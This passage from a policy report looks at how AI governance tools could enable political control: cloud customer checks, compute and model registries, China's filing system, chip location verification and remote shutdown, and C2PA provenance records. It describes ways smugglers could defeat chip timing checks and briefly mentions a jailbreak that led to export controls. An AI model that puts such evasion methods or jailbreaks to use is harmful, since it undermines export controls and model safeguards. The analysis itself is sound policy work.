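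Providers might also turn customers away without being ordered to. Violations of the Commerce rule could bring civil or criminal penalties, and a company risks little by refusing a customer who looks suspicious. Similarly, according to Egan and Heim, American banks largely neglected their reporting duties until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, after which reports rose sharply. A cloud company that could be fined, and that has only a vague profile of "high-risk" customers, might well refuse an exile group with anonymous donors. It would be acting out of caution, much like governments that over-regulate charities under FATF's rules, but the refusal would be hard to distinguish from deliberate exclusion.

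Allison and Triolo suggest that AI developers report to their own governments instead, which would share selected information with each other. American cloud companies would only confirm that the reports had been made. This would limit one government's power over foreign developers, but it would not protect developers from their own governments.

### What the US Constitution protects

The last and simplest route is for the police to ask for the records. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government. Lu examines how far it would protect a cloud customer, which depends heavily on the kind of information the police want.

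Under the Fourth Amendment, the government conducts a search when it violates a person's actual and reasonable expectation of privacy. Customers who encrypt their data plainly expect privacy, but courts have not settled whether that expectation is reasonable for data in the cloud. Those who think it is compare encryption to a locked briefcase. Orin Kerr, a law professor, argued in 2001 that encryption is closer to translating a text into another language, which the Fourth Amendment has not historically protected. Lu prefers the briefcase comparison, partly because the Supreme Court has since taken more account of how people use technology. In *Riley v. California* (2014), it required a warrant to search the contents of a phone, even one seized during an arrest.

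Identity and billing records probably fall under the third-party doctrine, which removes Fourth Amendment protection from information people voluntarily give to someone else, such as a company. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to the numbers a person dials, as distinct from what they say on the call, and several appeals courts have since treated IP addresses the same way. Lu concludes that records of compute bought and used would probably be unprotected, while encrypted content would remain protected. That distinction offers limited protection against political control. A government trying to identify the people behind an anonymous website needs their encrypted files less than it needs a name, a payment and an IP address, and a KYC check collects all three.

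The Fourth Amendment also restrains only the state and those who act for it. If a company searches its customers' data for its own reasons, the search is private, even if the company reports what it finds. Courts have applied this to companies that scan for images of child sexual abuse, and in one case accepted little more than Facebook's statement that it had an independent business purpose. Lu thinks cloud companies would have remained private actors under the Commerce rule, because it required them to report what they knew without requiring them to search. A law that forced them to inspect training data could make them agents of the government, and their searches would then have to meet the constitutional standard.

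A voluntary scheme may therefore face fewer constitutional limits than a compulsory one. Two members of Congress introduced such a scheme, the Cloud Security Act, in June 2026. It would let cloud companies choose to report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Voluntary reports still face some limits. Two federal appeal courts have held that if software flags a file and no employee opens it, the government's opening it can count as going beyond the private search. Two other appeal courts have allowed the government to open such files.

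Companies could also try to use their terms of service to settle whether customers have a reasonable expectation of privacy. Some judges have found that customers give it up by accepting such terms, while others have found that customers keep it even when the company reserves the right to look at their content. Lu finds no notice in the major cloud companies' terms that they will monitor customers' content for the police, which helps customers claim that privacy.

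The companies have some First Amendment arguments of their own, because the amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Courts usually allow compulsory business disclosures that are factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome. A customer's name or the size of a training run would probably qualify. A company's opinion on whether a customer's model could be used for harm might not, because it would be a judgment based on uncertain evidence. This part of the Commerce rule would therefore have been easier to challenge.

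Lu considers forced decryption the most vulnerable measure. Some American courts have treated computer code as a form of speech, and cloud companies advertise encryption as part of their commitment to privacy. Requiring them to write code that bypasses it would force them to contradict that commitment in a form those courts treat as speech. It would also expose every customer's data to find the few who might be training something dangerous, which is hard to defend as a narrow measure. Courts have not properly tested this argument. In 2016 the FBI demanded that Apple write software to bypass an iPhone's security, but it got into the phone by other means before the courts resolved the question. Some scholars also maintain that code that merely performs a function is not speech.

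Lu recommends that governments ask only for objective figures on compute use and for transaction records. This would keep governments out of customers' files and probably satisfy the courts, but regulators would learn less about what a model could do. The Constitution probably does not protect the identity records, so police could still obtain them easily unless Congress protected them or providers adopted proofs that confirm a customer is permitted without revealing who it is.

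## Registries of chips, training runs and models

A cloud company usually keeps its identity records to itself until an official asks for them. A registry gives the information to a public authority from the start. Some registries only require owners to give notice, while others require them to wait for permission.

Governments and researchers have set up or proposed registries for hardware, for large training runs, and for algorithms or models offered to the public.

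### Hardware

A hardware registry records who owns advanced chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues proposed an international one in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Manufacturers and resellers would report every transfer, and each chip could carry a unique identifier, so regulators would know how much compute each company and country had. The registry would help catch smugglers. It would also help verify any future treaty on training, because inspectors can't check chips they don't know about.

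President Biden's order of October 2023, which Trump later revoked, took a coarser approach, telling owners of very large computing clusters to report each cluster's location and computing power. The initial threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, about the combined capacity of 100,000 of the best Nvidia chips then on sale. The reports were meant for the government, not the public, and owners did not need approval.

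A list of clusters that size would cover a few companies and include almost no information about anyone's politics, but a list of individual chips would eventually include the addresses of universities, small firms and newsrooms. A government could also easily turn the chip list into a permit system, since it would already receive a report of every sale and could require sellers to wait for its consent.

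### Training runs and the compute threshold

A registry of training runs needs a rule for which runs to include. Lawmakers have mostly based this rule on the total number of operations (single additions or multiplications) used to train a model.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will, and the Commission publishes a list of such models. Although this step requires only notice, the Commission can also add models trained with less compute if it considers them equally capable, change the threshold, and in serious cases restrict or recall a model.

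California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report on each new model and tell the state's emergency services office about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a safety framework. California keeps no official list of training runs and doesn't require developers to get approval for them.

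An Nvidia H100, a widely used training chip, can realistically perform about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. At that speed, 100,000 chips would reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days. If an hour on one chip costs $2, the run would cost about $140 million. In the same time, 10,000 chips would reach the European threshold of 10^25 for $14 million, and only 100 chips would reach 10^23 for $140,000.

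Lowering the threshold a thousandfold therefore extends a registry from a handful of companies to university laboratories. Biden's order, which *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes as the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier AI development, set a precedent by using a threshold of 10^26 operations for most models but 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequence data. The lower threshold was sensible because a fairly small biological model might help someone design a pathogen. But a government that wanted to watch universities could make the same reduction and give a similar reason, and few voters would notice.

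How much a registry reveals also depends on what developers have to enter. A censor would learn little from a company name, a date and a number of operations, but could learn much more from a description of the training data, which might show, for instance, that a history department was training a model on banned newspapers.

### China's filing system

In China, the duty to file depends on a model's audience, not its size. It applies to services with "public opinion" attributes or "social mobilization" capabilities. A small public chatbot therefore has to file, while a much larger model that a factory uses internally does not. Chinese regulators were already using this phrase in 2018, before generative AI became popular, in rules for forums, chat groups, livestreams and other services through which the public could express opinions or organise.

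The filing system is a poor example of repurposing, because its trigger was political from the start.

Providers of generative AI must file the algorithm with the central office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and the generative service with its provincial office, a process that *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) calls "dual filing". On paper, the algorithm filing is close to a notification. Under rules from 2022, a provider has ten working days after launch to submit its documents, and if they are complete, the regulator has 30 working days to issue a number.

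Filing the generative service is more demanding. The provider first needs a safety assessment, which covers political content among other things. According to The Diplomat's *Aligning AI With China’s Authoritarian Value System*, the provider can do the assessment itself or hire an outside agency, and little is known about how it works. The provider then applies through the local office, and the national regulator completes the filing and publishes the result.

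Apps that only call a model somebody else has filed can go through a simpler process, called registration, which local offices handle. This spares small developers a lot of paperwork. It also lets the regulator influence hundreds of apps by supervising the models they run on, since an app usually inherits its model's refusals.

China's list of filed generative AI services has grown quickly. It had 346 services at the end of March 2025, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025), and 748 by the end of that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports 1,245 filed services by 31 October 2026, plus 955 registered apps and functions. The regulator added 133 filings in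 September and October, including three for services that run on phones and one for a service that imitates human interaction.

In China, a provider can't legally launch a service without filing it, so filing works as permission, even though the Chinese word for it, *bei'an* (备案), suggests only putting something on record. A company whose service is already on the list may have to file again to change it. A headline of 9 November 2026, listed beside Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026), reports that Apple's AI service had completed filing to add tablets and laptops. That suggests the regulator controls which devices a service runs on as well as whether it can launch.

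Apps must also display their model's name and filing or registration number, either prominently or on their product page. Users can then check what they are using, and an inspector can spot an unregistered service without a technical investigation.

In one respect this is more transparent than Biden's order, because the public can see the list. The 1,245 filings show that many companies can get through, but the notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China gives no figures for refused applications, providers that gave up, or models that developers made more cautious in order to pass.

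### From a list to a veto

The United States has no such permit system, but Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has asked for part of one. In June 2026 he wrote that the government should be able to block dangerous deployments (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Under his plan, a compute threshold would determine which models had to be audited, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

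Amodei's November essay went further and proposed also letting the government block "internal frontier training/deployments" that posed "an unacceptable risk to the public", as quoted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for risks related to biology, cybersecurity and loss of control, and for "other key national security risks".

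The safety argument starts from the fact that a model can do harm before its release. Thieves might steal it, or the company might lose control of it during internal use, and a veto over releases would then come too late. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". He wants a legal requirement because one defecting company could endanger the public even if all the others behave well.

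This is a good argument against relying on voluntary promises, but it does not show that an agency could tell which training runs are dangerous. An untrained model has no abilities to test, so officials would have to extrapolate from its predecessor or stop the run partway through and examine the partly trained model. Either way, they would be making a forecast, which is difficult to disprove in an appeal.

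Amodei's preferred way of setting the limits adds to this discretion. According to *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay (Parekh, 2026), Amodei suggested in September either limiting the compute used for capabilities research or blocking models that reached a certain capability without matching safeguards. He now prefers the second. Parekh calls the combined proposals "something close to a license to train", since an agency could stop a model even without an imminent risk.

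Setting thresholds by capability instead of compute would track danger better and reward developers for making models safer, but it would also give officials more discretion. Anyone with the billing records can check whether a training run passed 10^26 operations, while whether a model is "too capable" depends on which tests the agency chooses and how it reads the results. A government could much more easily skew that judgment against a company it disliked. It might never need to, because a company with billions of dollars at stake would have a strong incentive to keep officials happy.

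Amodei anticipates some of this and asks for a "well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Congress would have to write that process, and recent American practice is not encouraging. In June 2026 the Trump administration put export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut off access to both. Masnick (2026) reports that the controls were prompted by a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, and that Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had alerted the government. A jailbreak of a model with strong hacking abilities is a real security concern, so the episode does not prove a political motive. But *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (Axios, 2026) noted that the country had no clear answer about who should make such decisions or on what evidence. *The government's AI guardrails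 are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reports that two months later the administration was still developing a process for advanced models, and that many of its details were confidential.

The independence of the testers is also in doubt. The obvious agency to run the tests is the Commerce Department's AI centre, known as CAISI and later CAISSI. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the centre, which is supposed to be independent, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Nobody has shown that the request changed a test result. The request would matter much more if a test result could stop a company from training its next model.

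David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, objects on different grounds. He calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company is using regulation to protect itself from competitors. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that the plan imposes "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that would be too high for the many small custom models businesses use.

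Whether Sacks is right depends largely on the threshold. At 10^26 operations, the rules would not apply to a business that adapts a small model for its own use. At 10^23 operations they might, and a capability threshold could also cover small models as training methods improve. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about small models, especially open-weight ones. That is a reasonable answer on safety, but it strengthens Sacks's argument about cost because it is a reason to cover more developers.

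Other critics think Amodei's company already has too much influence. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to the September essay, Karpf (2026) stressed that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. But Karpf also considers an unregulated race the worst option, so his criticism supports giving the power to somebody other than the companies. Mowshowitz (2026), a critic from the safety side, finds Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but agrees with Amodei that states should be free to pass stricter laws than Congress. Dividing power between governments often protects against abuse, but it can make abuse easier if each government has a veto, because a developer may then need approval from all of them.

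A weaker design would require testing but give the government no veto. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which the federal centre must evaluate a model before release but cannot block it, and the developer can go ahead if the centre misses a deadline. The institute warns that the requirement would have little force unless the centre had enough staff and tools to keep up. But the deadline does stop officials from holding up a company by not answering. In China, a service stays off the market until its filing is complete. A law based on Amodei's proposal would have to specify whether a developer may proceed if the agency hasn't answered. In the example above, leaving 100,000 chips idle for a month while an agency decided would cost the developer about as much as the training run itself.

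## Checking where AI chips are

A chip registry records where owners say their chips are, and location verification tests whether that is true. Governments want the test mainly to detect smuggling. American officials have no reliable way to tell where an export-controlled chip goes after the first legal sale.

### The evidence of smuggling

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* lists a good deal of evidence that AI chips are being diverted, although Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". The New York Times found vendors at a Shenzhen market openly selling Nvidia's H100 chips. Singapore charged three men with fraud, reportedly over chips bound for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The Financial Times found that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion had reached China in three months.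 AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 chips, worth $300 million, went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, told Transformer that a shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country usually imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China. He said some shipments contain a handful of chips and others 10,000.

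CSET's September 2026 report *Tracking AI Chips* calls the diversion of chips indisputable but says its volume is unknown. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

### How a timing check works

The leading technical proposal relies on the time signals take to travel. A trusted server, called a landmark, sits at a known location and sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret cryptographic key stored inside it and sends the result back. The signature proves that this particular chip replied, and because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The server measures how long the exchange takes.

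Signals in fibre-optic cable travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a signal takes *T* milliseconds to go from a server to a chip and back, the chip is at most about 100 × *T* km from the server.

Suppose an exporter has sold a chip to a data centre in Singapore, and a server there messages the chip and gets a reply 12 milliseconds later. The signal spent at most 6 milliseconds travelling in each direction, so the chip is within 1,200 km of the server. The chip can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

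A slow reply narrows down the chip's location much less than a fast one. If a reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip might be 4,000 km away, or it might be in the next building on a congested network. One server can therefore establish only the chip's maximum distance from it. Even with the 12-millisecond reply, the chip could be anywhere in a large circle that includes Kuala Lumpur, Jakarta and Ho Chi Minh City.

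Adding servers narrows the area, because the chip must be inside every server's circle. If a second server in Kuala Lumpur gets its reply in 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 200 km of that city. This excludes Singapore and leaves part of Malaysia and a small part of the Sumatran coast.

Indirect network routes make the circles larger than they need to be. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* gives the example of data sent from Moscow to New York by way of Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki. It travelled 11,050 km between cities about 7,500 km apart.

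A smuggler could also delay a chip's replies, which makes the chip look farther away. This doesn't help a chip in Shenzhen pass for one in Singapore if the system treats each delay as an upper bound on distance. But if the system treats delays as estimates of distance, the smuggler could shift the chip's estimated position by slowing its replies to some servers.

Relaying the challenge doesn't help much either. A computer in Singapore could forward it to the chip in Shenzhen, but it would have to wait for the chip's signature, so the reply would still take at least 26 milliseconds. If someone had extracted the chip's key, the computer in Singapore could sign the challenge itself and avoid this delay.

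A better-funded smuggler could use dark fibre, which is cable that carries no ordinary internet traffic. Signals on it avoid congestion and detours, though they still travel no faster than 200 km per millisecond. Chips in permitted locations often reply slowly, so officials might accept any reply within 30 milliseconds. A chip in Shenzhen with a nearly straight private cable might then pass the check.

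Radio and satellite links can be faster than fibre. To allow for them, officials could assume that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. The 12-millisecond reply would then put the chip within 1,800 km of Singapore, which still excludes Shenzhen. But this stricter assumption makes it harder for honest owners to prove where their chips are. After some experiments with real network times, IAPS expected that chips fairly close to a server would often fail such a check, perhaps more than half the time.

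Estimates of how precisely a chip can be located, at best, vary. IAPS cites algorithms with a median error below 10 km with many well-placed servers, while Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET for a figure of about 20 miles. Either is precise enough to identify the country a chip is in, except near borders, but far too coarse to find a newspaper's office.

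A smuggling check only has to establish that a chip is not in a restricted country, which it can do without finding where the chip is. IAPS thinks this narrower check is probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible. Locating a chip anywhere in the world requires many more servers and reveals more about its owner.

### Satellites, inspections and shipping records

Satellite positioning is much more precise, to between about 3 and 100 metres, but its signals are weak inside data centres and easy to fake. IAPS cites an experiment in which researchers faked the signals with about $200 of equipment. In another, a University of Texas team used fake signals to steer a yacht off course without its instruments showing anything wrong.

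An inspector who visits a data centre can count the chips. Avellar (2026) considers such visits effective in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, but so costly that officials should save them for high-risk exports. A live video tour costs less, but the owner could stage it or generate it with AI.

Shipping records show where an exporter said the chips were going, which is the information a shell company falsifies. American authorities have secretly put tracking devices in shipments they thought likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A hidden tracker can follow a chip only until someone unpacks the box, but it works in transit, when a timing check is of little use because the chip isn't switched on.

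CSET concludes that timing checks, with inspections to follow up suspicious results, would be the most robust feasible system. It expects the checks to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but thinks their "significant shortcomings" have received too little attention. IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost under $1 million for several years. Transformer reports another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Even the higher figure is only an eighth of the value of a single $100 million smuggled shipment.

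### Nvidia's own software

Transformer reports that a timing check worked on H100 chips in a demonstration that used ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks. The demonstration showed that the method can run on existing hardware, but didn't test it against a smuggler with money and time.

Nvidia has since built something similar into a product, Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025 as a tool for customers to monitor their own chips across data centres. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and uses server data and communication delays to check whether chips are where they should be.

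On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the tool, as Martin reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips. Nvidia gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News. Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026) describes both this requirement and Nvidia's new post of compliance chief, who will report to Huang and the board. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud providers in Southeast Asia must also join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners.

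Nvidia can make its customers report where their chips are without a law requiring it, because a cloud company that depends on Nvidia for its next shipment can hardly refuse. The company also has no court or regulator to appeal to if Nvidia treats it unfairly.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been working on a legal requirement since May 2025, when Senator Tom Cotton and a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives introduced the Chip Security Act. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act*, the House version, would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Companies with export licences would have to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had a different user or had been tampered with. The department could also record the location and current user of every exported chip.

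The first version covered much more than location. It required the department to study further mechanisms within a year, including "workload verification methods" and ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function. Any mechanism the department judged appropriate would then have become mandatory for exports. The mechanisms could serve any national security or foreign policy objective that the Secretary of Commerce considered appropriate, so repurposing them abroad would have been legal from the start.

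Later versions are milder. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed one in March 2026 that extended the deadline to a year and let the department choose among several kinds of check. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that this version calls for "periodic" inspections rather than surprise ones, so an owner could move chips off site before inspectors came.

In June 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga offered another version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would first require an assessment of which mechanisms are feasible and what they would cost. The department would report to Congress within 210 days, propose rules within 270 and issue final ones within a year. On-site audits, timing checks and sworn statements by a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for could each satisfy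 the requirement. The amendment covers only chips outside the United States that are made or marketed for data centres.

The amendment no longer mentions workload verification or the open-ended foreign policy aim. But it still allows the department to study any method of preventing unauthorised "use, access, or exploitation" and to keep the record of locations and users. It lets the Secretary add any country to the list of forbidden destinations and sets no criteria for doing so.

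The amendment also has a clause on remote shutdown. Under it, nothing in the amendment directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that might hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing makes a chip work only in certain places). The clause is useful evidence of what Congress intends, but it doesn't forbid the Secretary from requiring such a mechanism. Another clause preserves the department's other export control powers.

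The Chip Security Act had not become law by early December 2026. In October, the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's version had only got through committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the act and two other chip measures to the final bill (Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal says Scott's approval was the last one needed. A day later the leaders had still not released the text. Faisal describes the act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that companies will keep some choice of method.

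### The industry's objections

In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked Congress for a full review of technical feasibility before it legislated. In March 2026 the association described the requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The assessment at the start of the June amendment gives the industry much of what it asked for.

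The claim that tracking chips is infeasible has become harder to defend. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). This is only Foster's account, since Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. But Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence two weeks later makes his account more believable.

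The objections about security and trust are stronger. Software that reports from inside a chip gives hackers another target, and the 2025 bill itself directed the department to examine whether the mechanisms would introduce new vulnerabilities. Foreign customers may also avoid a product that reports to an American company or agency. If enough of them bought from Huawei instead, the United States would lose the sales and the information.

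The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the act, replies that location data would stay with companies unless they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That is too reassuring, because both Huizenga's bill and his amendment let the Commerce Department compile its own record and demand the information needed to maintain it. The fund also rejects comparisons with the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s with a built-in way for the government to read messages. It is right about timing checks, which don't expose what a chip is computing.

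CSET would have a third party certified by the government run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. It also wants a single body to be responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, even after resale. That would close the gap that shell companies use, but it would also gather the locations of the world's exported AI chips in one place, where a government could more easily obtain them.

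Another objection is that location doesn't reveal who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* notes that a chip in Singapore might be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. A location check would give the same result in both cases, so governments that want to tell them apart will also need identity checks. Martin reports that Nvidia will also apply new Commerce Department rules on remote access to chips. Location checks and identity checks each give governments a reason to add the other, and together they link a chip to the person using it.

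### From location to remote shutdown

Nobody has reported a government using chip locations against its critics, and location alone would be a poor tool for that because private citizens seldom own data-centre chips. Checking locations mainly gives the United States power over foreign states that want chips they aren't allowed to have, and over companies that might supply them. Officials could still harm a company by using the data selectively. For example, if a newspaper criticised the government, they could investigate its cloud provider over chips that failed a timing check and ignore similar failures elsewhere.

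IAPS stresses that its system would let owners make verifiable claims about their chips and would not allow "invasive, unilateral monitoring". That is true while replying is voluntary, but not once an export licence depends on the reply. The June amendment would permit a rule requiring a report to the government whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden countries. An honest owner would then have to explain a failed check caused by a slow network.

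Metering counts how much computing a chip does. Cloud bills already show this for rented chips, and metering would extend it to chips that a company or university owns. It would be a practical way to enforce the compute thresholds for registering training runs. Location data can provide a crude version, because IAPS notes that anyone who finds a large cluster of chips can roughly estimate the size of model it could train. A citizen would have little to fear from metering unless it spread to personal computers.

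Restricting workloads means limiting what a chip will do, for example by slowing the connections between chips so that each still works but thousands of them can't easily train a large model together. This could constrain a foreign government's AI programme or a company without a permit. Slowing connections is badly suited to censorship, because a model that criticises the president does much the same arithmetic on the chip as one that forecasts the weather. The danger to free expression would be greater if chips ran only software that an authority had signed. The authority could then refuse to sign a model because of its political output, and nobody could run that model on those chips.

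Remote shutdown would give an operator the most power. IAPS suggests that regulators could eventually disable chips whose location they can't verify, and compares this to printer cartridges that work only in one region. It also describes a system already used on ordinary people's phones, in which a mobile network can check a phone's unique number against a list of stolen phones and refuse the connection. The same system would block a dissident's phone if someone added its number to the list.

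Shutting down a data centre affects everyone who depends on it. An American official could threaten to disable the Nvidia chips that a foreign government's ministries run on, and might get concessions without doing so. Most such pressure would be ordinary, if rough, diplomacy. It would become political control if the official wanted the foreign government to silence an exile broadcaster, or if a government disabled the chips of a domestic company that hosted opposition websites. Readers of those sites would lose access too, even though nobody had checked their identity or located their computers.

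Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced chips, which would be verified before a chip could connect. If the licences expire, a chip would stop unless an official renewed its licence, whereas a kill switch only stops a chip if an official acts. A government could therefore punish a company by leaving its renewal unprocessed. Hardware that needs several parties' consent before a chip stops would make this harder.

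A chipmaker that can check where its chips are may need little more technical work to be able to shut them down. James Petrie, a security expert at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that Nvidia's processors already contain the key needed for location checks, and a software update could put it to use. Another update might add a shutdown function. Making one that a determined owner couldn't remove would be harder, and IAPS leaves the details of such a design to other work.

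### China's questions about backdoors

In 2025, after the Chip Security Act was introduced, Chinese authorities questioned Nvidia about the security of its chips, including this kind of function. Transformer's account suggests that the bill had fuelled their concerns. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no "kill switches" or encrypted backdoors and that both were bad ideas. Transformer adds that timing checks don't need kill switches or backdoors, and that the act did not require them.

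The episode is some evidence of how a buyer may react to the possibility of a backdoor, though it is not evidence that Nvidia's chips had one. A foreign ministry or bank can't easily inspect a chip's internal software, and a denial that is true today may no longer be true after next year's update. An engineer can easily distinguish checking a chip's location from switching it off, but a customer who distrusts the American government has little reason to rely on that distinction.

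China is an unusual buyer, though. Its government wants companies to use domestic chips, so it benefits from doubts about Nvidia whether or not it shares them. It also objects to American chip controls in general. In July 2026 it called the plan to put the three measures in the defence bill a threat to global supply chains, as Chow reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). The reaction of a friendlier customer, such as a Malaysian cloud company or a European university, would be better evidence.

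Nvidia has a commercial reason to resist remote shutdown as long as customers can buy elsewhere. The risk of losing those customers also restrains the American government, which wants the world to depend on American chips. This restraint is fairly weak for now, because Huawei's chips are still well behind Nvidia's in quality and supply, and a customer who needs the best hardware may have to accept whatever conditions come with it.

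## Provenance records and labels that can identify their makers

Almost everyone takes photographs, and a provenance record can show which device took a photograph, when and where, and sometimes who was holding the device. This helps a newspaper check that a picture of an airstrike is genuine, but it could also help a government find the photographer.

### How C2PA records work

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of more than 300 organisations, publishes the C2PA standard. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the Leica M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera to support it. Suppose a photographer takes one to a protest.

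For each picture, the camera writes statements about the file, called assertions. C2PA (2025) lists 20 standard types, and makers of cameras and software can add their own. Every record must include a list of actions, such as "created" or "edited", and a hash, which is a fixed-length number that the camera calculates from the picture's data. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct another picture with the same hash.

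The camera then gathers the assertions into a claim and signs the claim with a secret key stored in the camera, as a chip does in a location check. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which a certificate links to its owner. Certification authorities issue these certificates, much as they do for websites, and C2PA keeps a trust list of the authorities it accepts.

To check the picture, a program recalculates the hash and compares it with the recorded one. It then verifies the signature and looks for the certificate's issuer on the trust list. If someone has brightened the sky in an editor that doesn't support C2PA, the hashes differ and the check fails. An editor that does support it adds a new signed record of the change and keeps the camera's record. By the time a newspaper publishes the picture, the file may contain a record from every tool used on it.

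A successful check shows that nobody has altered the picture since a trusted device or program signed it, but the picture can still be misleading, because a camera will sign a photograph of a staged arrest just as it would a real one. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, argue that the specifications are inadequate even for verifying provenance.

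### Watermarks and visible labels

A visible label is a notice for the viewer, such as "AI-generated" in the corner of an image. An invisible watermark is a pattern in the pixels or sound that people don't notice but software can detect. A C2PA record is normally stored in the same file as the picture but separately from the image data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove this record. A watermark is more likely to survive them because it is part of the picture.

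How much a watermark reveals depends on how much data it holds. A one-bit watermark can only indicate that AI made the image, which is true of millions of images. A 40-bit watermark can hold a different number for each of about a trillion images, and whoever keeps the list of numbers may be able to look up which account made each image.

C2PA allows toolmakers to combine records and watermarks. The watermark holds an identifier that software uses to find a copy of the record in an online store called a manifest repository. Software can also search with a fingerprint, which it calculates from the picture's appearance without adding anything to the file. Fingerprints match similar pictures as well as identical ones, so C2PA recommends that a person review the results.

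These methods make records more durable, but they also defeat the most obvious precautions a photographer can take, such as deleting the record or posting a screenshot. If a repository holds a copy of the record, a stranger could still recover it from the picture, even though the photographer may believe the picture is anonymous. The coalition's own harm assessment, C2PA (2024), warns that a repository may reattach private information that the creator had removed. C2PA doesn't run the repositories, and each operator can set its own privacy policy.

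### Where identity can leak

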